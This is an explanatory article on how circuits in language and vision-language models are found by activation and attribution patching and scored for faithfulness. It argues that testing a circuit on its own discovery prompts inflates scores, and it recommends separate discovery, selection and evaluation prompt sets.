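# Discovery and evaluation prompts in testing circuits found in language and vision-language models

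## How a circuit is found and scored

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think carries out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name or counting the objects in a picture. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks by their internal parts. To find a circuit, researchers run the network on a set of prompts and score each component by how much it matters to the network's behaviour on them. To test the circuit, they run prompts with the rest of the network disabled and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Using the same prompts for both steps can make a circuit look better than it is.

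In an early and much-studied case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences like "Anna and Paul were in the kitchen. Paul handed a cup to", where the next word should be "Anna". Their explanation, published in *Interpretability in the Wild*, involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They judged it by three criteria, including faithfulness, which is still the usual test of a circuit.

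### The parts of a model

A language model takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number at each position. A component's activation is its output on a given prompt. After the last layer, the model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

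Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running total at each position, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that an early component can therefore influence a much later one directly. For this reason, researchers draw the model as a graph, with components as the nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A circuit can be a set of nodes or a set of edges.

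Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into components, and a finer division makes the search much larger. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components if heads and whole MLP blocks are counted, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if neurons are counted. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), the main study of circuits in vision-language models, uses a still finer division, treating each head or neuron at each token position as a separate component.

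A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. In the three models of that study (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B), an image encoder turns the patches of a picture into a sequence of visual token embeddings. An adapter, where the model has one, projects these into the space of the text embeddings. The language decoder then takes visual and text tokens as one sequence and generates the answer. The same heads and neurons process both kinds of token, so a method built for text carries over to pictures. It carries over less directly to some other designs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* also covers Llama-3.2-Vision, where visual information enters through separate cross-attention layers and the patching code has to be different.

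Nikankin and colleagues gave their models five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. Each circuit component is tied to a token position, so its score is meaningful across prompts only if that position always holds the same kind of token. They therefore fitted all prompts of a task to a template and dropped those that did not fit.

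### Patching one component at a time

The search starts from two prompts, an original and a counterfactual that has the same form but a different answer. For the sentence about Anna and Paul, the counterfactual could be "Anna and Paul were in the kitchen. Anna handed a cup to". The search tracks the logit difference, which is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Paul". Suppose this difference is 4.0 on the original prompt.

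1. Run the counterfactual prompt and record the activation of every component.
2. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the recorded one, and let the rest of the model compute onwards from there.
3. Read off the new logit difference. If it has fallen from 4.0 to 3.1, this component contributed 0.9 on this prompt.
4. Do the same for every other component and every other prompt, average each component's effects over the prompts, rank the components and keep the top few percent.

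The overwriting in the second step is activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that patching has an advantage over setting an activation to zero because it only gives a component values that it would really produce on some input. The counterfactual also determines which task the circuit is for. If it swaps in a random third name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, and the components that do this may not be the ones that tell Anna from Paul.

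The counterfactual for an image can be another image. Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with a random prompt from the same task that had a different answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead adds enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. It then patches in the reverse direction, restoring one component at a time to its original value and measuring how much of the logit difference returns.

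### The fast approximation

Patching each component on each prompt takes a full run of the model, so *n* prompts and *k* components require on the order of *n* times *k* runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. This is impractical for the finest components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted each neuron separately at each token position and found 2.7 billion components for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

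Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as one activation changes. Multiplying that rate by the difference between the component's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts approximates the effect of patching it. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effects for all components.

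The weak point is that a gradient is only valid nearby. A component may sit on a flat stretch of the curve, where its gradient is zero although moving it all the way to the counterfactual value would change the answer a great deal. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the version that Nikankin and colleagues used, the score of a component is

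$$E(u,p,p') = \left|\,(a_{u,p'} - a_{u,p}) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}(r,r')}{\partial a_{u}}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{i}{k}(e-e')}\right|$$

Here $u$ is the component, $p$ is the original prompt with answer $r$, and $p'$ is the counterfactual prompt with answer $r'$. The component's activations on the two prompts are $a_{u,p}$ and $a_{u,p'}$, and $\mathrm{LD}(r,r')$ is the logit of $r$ minus the logit of $r'$. The input embeddings of the two prompts are $e$ and $e'$. The expression at the foot of the bar is the input on which the model runs when the gradient is computed. This input is a blend of the two embeddings, a fraction $i/k$ of the way from the counterfactual to the original, and there are $k = 5$ blends. The activation is a single number for a neuron and a vector for a head, in which case the multiplication is a dot product.

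For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3.0 on the original prompt and 1.0 on the counterfactual, with gradients of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at the five blends. The last blend is the original prompt, so plain attribution patching would use the gradient of 0 and score the neuron 0. Averaging the five gradients gives 0.3, so the score becomes |(1.0 − 3.0) × 0.3| = 0.6.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, looking at the five components with the largest true effects. The average error of plain attribution patching was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. Integrated gradients, in a form that treats each head separately and needs more compute, cut the error from 18% to 3% for the name task on GPT-2, but only from 69% to 64% for factual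 recall on the small model Pythia-410M. Such errors can change which components are included in the circuit. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the approximation, so a circuit made of the approximation's top 20 heads would have left it out.

Exact patching is also an imperfect guide, because it scores each component alone, and the effect of disabling many at once can differ from the sum of the single effects. Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching of edges gave the best circuits for the name task on GPT-2 but not on Qwen-2.5, although they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. The final test of a circuit therefore runs the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, rather than relying on the scores.

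### From scores to a circuit

Each component now has one score per prompt, and these scores must be combined to rank the components. The ranking can depend on whether and when the absolute value, shown by the vertical bars in the formula, is taken. Nikankin and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt, then average. Hanna and colleagues average the signed scores, then take the absolute value, as do Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. A third option is to keep the sign throughout and choose the highest values. The three rules disagree in an invented example with three components and four prompts. A positive score means that the component supports the right answer.

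| Component | Effects on four prompts | Signed average | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The signed average puts A first, the absolute value after averaging puts C first, and the absolute value before averaging puts B first. Kramár and colleagues justify the last rule on the grounds that a component with strong effects in opposite directions on different prompts would otherwise cancel out and look unimportant. This is a good reason if B really does something different on different prompts, but the rule is harmful if B's effects are only noise. Noise around zero averages out over enough signed scores, but absolute values are never negative, so their average stays above zero however many prompts one adds.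 For this reason, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It resamples the prompts many times, recomputes the scores on each resample, and keeps only edges whose scores have a consistent sign.

Absolute values also hide whether a component helps or hinders. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports an experiment that ranked individual weights by absolute score, set the top 10,000 to zero, and measured the model's error on the same 64 examples used for the ranking. In 16 of 18 conditions, the error rose more than when random weights were set to zero, and in the other two the error fell. Whether a circuit should include hindering components depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score when they look for the parts that make the model good at a task, and by magnitude when they want to reproduce everything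 the model does, including its mistakes.

The last step is to choose how much of the ranked list to keep. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual rule as taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80%. Nikankin and colleagues applied this rule to components instead of edges. They tried 0.1%, 0.5% and then every whole percentage up to 100%, and stopped at the first size above 80% faithfulness. Their text circuits contained 7% of all components on average and their picture circuits 15%, a difference they attribute to pictures having more tokens. Choosing a size this way requires its own prompts, so careful researchers set aside a selection subset for it.

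### Faithfulness

To score a circuit, one runs the original prompt while every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the counterfactual prompt. This is ablation. Other studies ablate with zeros or with average activations, which can change the score. The logit difference that remains is then placed on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{all ablated}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

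Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0. With every component ablated, the model in effect processes the counterfactual prompt, where "Paul" is the right answer, so the difference becomes negative, say −2.0. The circuit alone reaches 2.8. Its faithfulness is (2.8 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.80, meaning it recovers 80% of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full model. Dividing 2.8 by 4.0 would give 0.70, because that treats the fully ablated model's logit difference as zero instead of −2.0.

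The formula can give results below 0 or above 1. The result exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which happens if the ablation has disabled components that reduced the model's preference for that answer. A circuit at 5.2 in the example would score 1.20. Mueller and colleagues averaged faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so a score of 1 would result from matching the full model at every size. Circuits for the name task on Gemma-2 reached 3.70. They had chosen these circuits by signed score, which favours helpful components. A circuit that scores above 1 describes the model less well than one that scores 1.

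A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than no circuit at all, because the parts it keeps push the model further towards the wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition that scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. In the example above, −0.17 corresponds to a logit difference of about −3.0.

Faithfulness scores can also be extreme when the full model barely distinguishes the two answers on a prompt, because the ratio's denominator is then close to zero. Wu and colleagues followed one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small for which they had found a separate circuit. With 31 edges, the circuit's faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but with more edges the distance rose to about 80. The circuit had not become that much worse, and they attribute such scores mostly to the small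 denominator.

The order of averaging therefore matters. Suppose the worked example had a second prompt, on which the full model has a logit difference of 0.1, the ablated model 0 and the circuit −0.4. Faithfulness on that prompt would be −4.0, and the mean of the two ratios would be −1.6. Summing the numerators and denominators before dividing would give 4.4 / 6.1, or 0.72. Nikankin and colleagues define faithfulness as a mean of ratios over prompts, while Hanna and colleagues normalise performance on the task as a whole. The latter method is safer when some prompts have small logit differences, because those prompts add little to either sum.

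### The two subsets of prompts

Researchers find the circuit by scoring components on the discovery subset of prompts. They keep the evaluation subset for the final test and don't use it for any earlier choice. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, put 75% of the prompts for each task and modality into discovery and 25% into evaluation.

Researchers score components using only the discovery subset. They run each prompt with its counterfactual, measure each component's effect by patching or estimate it, average the effects, and rank the components. They fix the circuit's list of components before using the evaluation subset. Each evaluation prompt has its own counterfactual, and the researchers run the prompt through the intact model, the model with everything ablated, and the circuit to obtain the three numbers in the faithfulness formula. They do not change the circuit in response to the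 result.

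## Why a circuit scores too well on the prompts it was found on

A researcher with no evaluation subset can still compute a faithfulness score by running the finished circuit on the discovery prompts again, but that score will usually be too high. Similarly, when a teacher picks the ten best students on one test, their marks on the next test are usually a little lower, because some of them were lucky the first time.

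1. A component's score is an average over a limited number of prompts. It equals the component's true average effect plus an error that depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample.
2. A component can reach the top of the ranking because its true effect is large, because its error is large and positive, or both. The errors of the chosen components are therefore positive on average.
3. Faithfulness on the discovery prompts depends on what the chosen components do on those same prompts, so the positive errors raise it too.
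4. New prompts bring new errors. These average out to zero, because they had no influence on which components the researcher chose. The circuit's faithfulness falls back to its true value.

"True" here means the average over all the prompts that the same source could have supplied. The generalization gap is the size of the fall:

$$\text{generalization gap} = \text{faithfulness}_{\text{discovery}} - \text{faithfulness}_{\text{evaluation}}$$

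A circuit that scores 0.86 on the discovery subset and 0.80 on the evaluation subset has a gap of 0.06. The argument implies that the gap is positive on average but not every time, since the evaluation prompts are also a sample and may happen to suit the circuit. The gap can also be positive when the circuit matches the full model better on the evaluation prompts. For example, a circuit that scores 1.10 on discovery and 1.02 on evaluation has a gap of 0.08, but its evaluation score is closer to the full model's score of 1.

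A component always has the same effect on a given prompt, so chance enters only through the choice of prompts. For example, a head in the name task might raise the logit of whichever name comes first in the sentence, adding 1 to the logit difference when that name is the right answer and subtracting 1 when it is wrong. If the right name comes first in half of all possible prompts, the head's true average effect is zero. But a sample of 100 prompts could contain 60 with the right name first, which would give the head a score of (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2. Because the head does help on average across those 100 prompts, it will also raise the faithfulness of any circuit that includes it when the researcher tests the circuit on those same prompts.

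### A toy case

Suppose a model has 10,000 components, none of which has any true effect on the task. Each component's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Over $n$ prompts, the scores then have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a researcher ranks the components by signed score and keeps the top 1%, the average score of those 100 components is

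$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\varphi(2.326)}{0.01} \approx \frac{2.67}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and 2.326 is the point with 1% of the curve's area above it. The average is about 0.27 with 100 prompts and about 0.08 with 1,000. On fresh prompts it is zero in both cases. For the head that promotes the first name, a score of 0.27 would mean that the right name came first in 63 or 64 of the 100 prompts, which is unusual for one head but not for the luckiest hundred out of 10,000.

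A real search also has useful components to find. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 have a true effect of 0.2 each, that effects add up, and that the researcher again keeps 100 components. The full model's total effect is 200 × 0.2 = 40 in arbitrary units, so a circuit's faithfulness is its total effect divided by 40. A circuit of 100 components can have a true faithfulness of at most 0.50, because 100 useful components add up to 20. The table gives the expected results.

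| Discovery prompts | Ranked by | Useful components among the 100 | Faithfulness on discovery prompts | Faithfulness on new prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | signed average | 55 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | signed average | 100 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | absolute value of the average | 44 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

With signed scores and 100 prompts, nearly half the circuit is useless, yet its discovery score is 0.77, well above the true maximum. Using 1,000 prompts lowers the discovery score and nearly doubles the true score, so a researcher who looked only at discovery scores would prefer the worse circuit. A small gap remains at 1,000 prompts even though every chosen component is useful, because the ranking selects the half of the 200 that happened to do best on those prompts.

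In the last row, the researcher ranks components by absolute value, so those with large negative errors enter the circuit along with those with large positive ones, and their errors cancel in the total. The gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.15, but the circuit is worse than before. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is good. The amount of inflation also depends on the ranking rule, and chance error inflates the discovery score most when components are ranked by signed value. Hanna and colleagues, among others, rank by absolute value. Nikankin and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging, which makes the score even less dependent on the sign of a component's chance error.

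The toy case is probably too pessimistic in two other ways. Real components that respond to the same feature of a prompt tend to score high or low by chance together, so 10,000 components offer fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a high score. The useful component in the toy case is also very noisy, since its effect varies by five times its mean. Researchers can measure how noisy the scores are in practice.

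### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The search takes the model, the prompts and the researcher's settings as inputs and returns a circuit. With another sample of prompts, it would return another circuit, so reporting only one doesn't show how much circuits differ between samples. Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for differences caused by the sample, and ask separately how robust the circuit is to changes in the settings.

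They tested the edge version of attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were the name task, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a sentence like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

For two of these tasks on GPT-2 small, they also ablated edges one by one to get exact scores for individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half its mean. For plain attribution patching it was more than the mean, so the approximation adds variation. Both ratios are far below the ratio of five in the toy case. After 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean for an edge with a ratio of 0.5, and 10% for an edge with a ratio of 1. Errors of that size will rarely remove a strong edge from the circuit, but they can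 change which edges near the cut-off are included, because many scores there lie close together.

Méloux and colleagues then changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the search many times. In bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts came up twice or more and others not at all. They also generated entirely new datasets, and they paraphrased the prompts. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 25 edges with 18 in common have an index of 18/32, or 0.56. That was also the average for bootstrap resamples, against 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The averages conceal large differences between models and tasks:

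| Task | Model | Bootstrap resamples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
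| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changes the circuit more than replacing them all. This may be partly because a bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, so the search has fewer distinct prompts to work with. But the datasets probably differed too, since the study took an existing dataset for the name task from one earlier paper and a prompt generator from another. On that task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under bootstrap resampling and on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling the same kind of prompts would be unlikely to quadruple the error, so the figure of 0.56 may reflect the existing dataset as much as the effect of resampling.

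The circuits were also small, so a difference of a few edges lowers the index sharply. With one standard group of settings, the name circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama had 7 edges. If two circuits of that size share 5 edges, they have 9 distinct edges between them, and the index is 5/9, or about 0.56.

Circuit error, the study's term for disagreement with the full model, averaged 0.44 for bootstrap resamples, 0.30 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average is lowest partly because the paraphrases did not cover subject–verb agreement, where the Llama circuits were wrong on about three quarters of prompts. Without that task, the averages for new datasets and paraphrases are almost equal, at 0.16 and 0.15.

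Méloux and colleagues measured all of these errors on the same prompts they used for discovery. They describe this as common practice and note that testing generalization would require a separate set of prompts. The errors they report are therefore probably lower than they would be on new prompts, and they do not report the size of the difference.

If different samples lead to different circuits, a gap is possible, but this instability doesn't show that there is one or how large it is. Two different circuits may work equally well on new prompts, for instance because the model has backup heads that can do the same job. If every sample led to the same circuit, the choice of components would not depend on the sample, and the expected gap would be zero. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small is close to this case, since it came out identical every time. Split-half agreement, a check on visual heads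 in vision-language models, can't show the size of the gap either.

Stable circuits can also perform poorly. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings instead of patching in a counterfactual. Moderate noise made the circuits less alike and less accurate. Stronger noise made them more alike again, but they performed poorly.

The circuits also depended heavily on the researcher's settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of ablation, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. On the name task, the overlap ranged from 0.07 to 1.00. For GPT-2 small on greater-than, they varied the settings and the sample together and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and only 7 in more than 80% of the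 circuits. This looks like a small dependable core and many edges that come and go, as one would expect if chance mostly decides which edges near the cut-off are included. They recommend that every report of a circuit include its average overlap and the variation in its error under bootstrap resampling, and justify the settings.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula, not the prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that integrated gradients give every blend of the two inputs the same weight, as if the activation moved in equal steps from its counterfactual to its original value. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation actually moves at that step. In the earlier example, the neuron's activation differs by 2.0 between the two prompts, and its gradients are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Integrated gradients treat each step as a move of 0.4 and give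 a score of 0.6. If the activation moves by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 instead, the CEAP score is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.30.

They proved that, for a function that sums separate branches, their scores always rank the branches by their true patching effects, while integrated gradients may not. They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from sets of about 10,000, for several tasks and for models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. The circuits their scores found on different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, and were about as faithful. A better formula thus removes some of the chance variation between circuits without more prompts.

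### Whether a frozen model leaves room to overfit

One might object that this is not overfitting in the usual sense, where a network adjusts many weights to its training data. In circuit discovery the weights stay frozen. The researcher computes one score per component and applies a single cut-off, which has little capacity to fit noise.

Ranking components and keeping the top ones can overfit even though the cut-off is a single number, because the ranking depends on a separate estimated score for each component. In the toy case, where effects add up, the 100 components with the highest signed scores are by definition the best 100 for the discovery prompts. Sorting the list therefore finds the combination with the highest discovery score among about 10<sup>242</sup> ways to choose 100 components from 10,000, and a learned search over all those combinations could not overfit more.

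The objection has some force in real models, because effects do not simply add up. The highest-ranked edges may not be the best combination even for the discovery prompts, and may not be a good one at all. Rai and colleagues tested circuits with 5% of the edges on test prompts from each circuit's own dataset. For plain attribution patching, 17 of 59 faithfulness scores were below 0.3, including four that were zero or negative. Scores this low probably result more from the crude approximation than from chance. A method that estimates the effects of combinations so poorly is also less likely to find one that works only by chance.

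Learned masks have more. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the model's weights but attach a trainable number between 0 and 1 to each edge. At 1, the edge carries its original activation; at 0, it carries the counterfactual one; in between, it carries a blend. Training adjusts all these numbers together to solve

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c$$

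Here $x$ is the original prompt and $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual. The output probabilities of the full model and the circuit are $p_G$ and $p_C$, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The condition forces the circuit to leave out at least a fraction $c$ of the edges. At the end, each number is rounded to 0 or 1.

This procedure fits one parameter per edge, or 3.88 million for the largest model in the study, Code Llama-13B. It optimises the edges together, directly minimising the difference between circuit and model, which is close to what the final test measures. Gradient descent can therefore find a group of edges that happens to reproduce the model's answers only on the training prompts, whereas a ranking would probably miss it. But Bhaskar and colleagues ran their method on as many as 100,000 examples, and a group of edges is much less likely to match the model on that many prompts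 by chance. We therefore cannot tell from the number of parameters alone which approach overfits more.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports little difference on held-out prompts between circuits chosen by training and circuits chosen by ranking attention heads by their exact signed effects. The training method learns one parameter per head, from 144 heads in GPT-2 small to 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. At each step it draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and adjusts the parameters to make sets with large effects more likely. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, both methods had an average faithfulness score of 0.59. The score averages over circuit sizes, gives extra weight to small circuits and does not reward values above 1. Ranking the same exact effects by magnitude gave 0.50, so the choice of ranking rule made more difference than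 the choice between training and signed ranking.

A tuned version of the trained method reached 0.61. But for each combination of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best of 24 to 76 configurations by the same score they report. Some of that small lead is probably luck of the kind described above, here from selecting whole configurations rather than components.

The tie at 0.59 is evidence against learned masks overfitting so badly that they are useless, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between discovery and held-out scores. The trained method may have found better combinations of heads and also overfitted more, with the two effects cancelling out. It also had at most 1,024 parameters, far fewer than a mask over edges, which may have limited how much it could overfit. Its training objective was how much damage patching the circuit does, not faithfulness. Separating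 these explanations would require each method's discovery score as well as its held-out score.

Few papers appear to report a circuit's score on both its discovery prompts and held-out prompts. Many researchers evaluate on the discovery prompts, as Méloux and colleagues observe, and those who hold prompts back report the result on the held-out ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, searches on 500 examples and reports faithfulness on the remainder. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its discovery prompts separate from the 100 used for validation and another 100 used for the final test, which measures how often a circuit gives the model's answer. Held-out results avoid the inflated score, but they don't show how inflated the discovery score would have been. The evidence for a gap is therefore mainly the statistical argument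 and the observed instability, and the gap's usual size remains uncertain. Measuring it would take little extra work, since a researcher who already has the circuit only needs to run the same faithfulness test on the discovery prompts.

### Luck and shared quirks

More prompts reduce the luck in a score but not the effect of anything that all the prompts have in common. One can write a component's score as

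$$\text{score} = t + q + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } \varepsilon = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is the component's average effect over every form the task can take, $q$ is the additional effect due to features shared by all the prompts in this dataset, $\varepsilon$ is luck, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one prompt to the next. As $n$ grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero and $q$ stays the same.

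Suppose a researcher writes every prompt from a template in which the right name comes first. The head that promotes the first name then adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt, so it scores 1 whether there are 100 prompts or 100,000. Because the score is the same in every sample, bootstrap resampling would show it to be perfectly stable. If the evaluation prompts come from the same template, the head scores 1 on them too, and the generalization gap is zero. But on sentences with the names in the other order, the head pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

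Templates have effects of this kind in real models. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group.

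## Separate prompts for finding, choosing and testing a circuit

Researchers usually still have choices to make after the search for a circuit. The search produces a ranked list of components, and the researcher must decide how many of the top components to include. Many researchers also try several scoring methods or ranking rules and keep whichever works best. If they use scores on the held-out prompts to make these choices, they are choosing the circuit and testing it on the same prompts, so its final score can still partly reflect luck.

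### Three uses of prompts

Researchers need three separate subsets of prompts. They search for candidate circuits on the discovery subset, compare the candidates and pick one on the selection subset, and test the chosen circuit on the evaluation subset. The candidates may differ in size, search method or settings. Machine learning has long divided data in the same way, into training, validation and test sets.

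A researcher with only two subsets, as in the 75/25 split of Nikankin and colleagues, has to make any such choice on one of them. Choosing on the discovery prompts tends to give a worse circuit, because discovery scores are usually too high and a circuit seems to reach its target before it does. With a generalization gap of 0.06, a circuit that just reaches a faithfulness of 0.80 on the discovery prompts has a faithfulness of about 0.74 on new ones. The researcher can still measure this drop on the evaluation prompts, since they weren't used to make the choice. Choosing on the evaluation prompts tends to give a better circuit but leaves no unused prompts to test it on.

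The best score becomes more inflated as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a researcher compares five equally good methods, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03, meaning that the sample of prompts typically moves it about that far from the true value. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be 0.035 too high on average. With ten methods it will be 0.046 too high, and with fifty 0.067. Real methods share some of their errors because the researcher runs them all on the same prompts, so the actual inflation is smaller. But many published improvements in faithfulness are no larger than these amounts.

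### The smallest circuit that passes

The most common choice is how large the circuit should be. As Rai and colleagues describe, researchers who apply the usual target of 80% faithfulness generally do so on the held-out test set. They test increasingly large circuits on those prompts, stop at the first one that passes, and report its score. This looks like a proper held-out test because the search for the circuit never used those prompts.

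Errors that raise a circuit's score are more likely to be reported than errors that lower it. A circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.78 passes if its error is +0.02 or more, and the procedure then stops and the paper reports the inflated score. If a circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.82 fails through bad luck, the researcher moves on to the next size and doesn't report the low score.

The table illustrates this with an invented model. True faithfulness rises by only 0.02 with each step in size across the first three rows, then rises steeply in the last row.

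| True faithfulness at successive sizes | Standard error | Errors at different sizes | Average reported score | Average true faithfulness | Chosen circuits truly below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, … | 0.03 | independent | 0.825 | 0.799 | 34% |
| 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, … | 0.03 | identical | 0.810 | 0.810 | 25% |
| 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, … | 0.01 | independent | 0.814 | 0.810 | 2% |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90, … | 0.03 | independent | 0.896 | 0.893 | 5% |

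In the first row, the reported score is 0.026 too high on average, and a third of the chosen circuits have true scores below the target, although all their reported scores meet it. If the researcher ran the chosen circuits on fresh prompts, about half would score below 0.80.

In the second row, the sample of prompts raises or lowers the score of every circuit size by the same amount. If it raises the scores by 0.03, the researcher stops one or two steps too early, and if it lowers them by 0.03, one or two steps too late. These errors cancel, so the reported scores are right on average. But they are nearly useless as measurements, because they all lie between 0.80 and 0.82 while the true faithfulness of the chosen circuits varies by about 0.03 in either direction.

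That narrow range is a consequence of the stopping rule. When the steps are small, the chosen circuit can hardly be far above the threshold, because the circuit one step smaller failed. If a paper reports 0.81 for each of ten tasks, those scores mostly reflect a threshold of 0.80. The tasks differ in the size at which their circuits passed, so size is the number to compare, although errors in measuring faithfulness now affect the size instead of the score. In the second row, an error of 0.03 in faithfulness shifts the size by about one and a half steps.

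Real searches probably fall between the first two rows. Two circuits of neighbouring sizes share nearly all their components and are tested on the same prompts, so most of their error is the same. But adding a few edges can change a score abruptly, as in the agreement prompt that Wu and colleagues followed, and each abrupt change gives a circuit another chance to pass by luck.

The bias is small when the researcher has many held-out prompts, as in the third row, or when faithfulness climbs steeply past the threshold, as in the fourth, because few sizes then have faithfulness close enough to 0.80 for luck to matter. Trying only a few sizes helps for the same reason. A researcher can check most of this by plotting faithfulness against size. Which prompts were used to choose the size makes little difference if faithfulness jumps from 0.60 to 0.90 between two neighbouring sizes, but a good deal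 if it rises slowly just under 0.80 over a long range of sizes.

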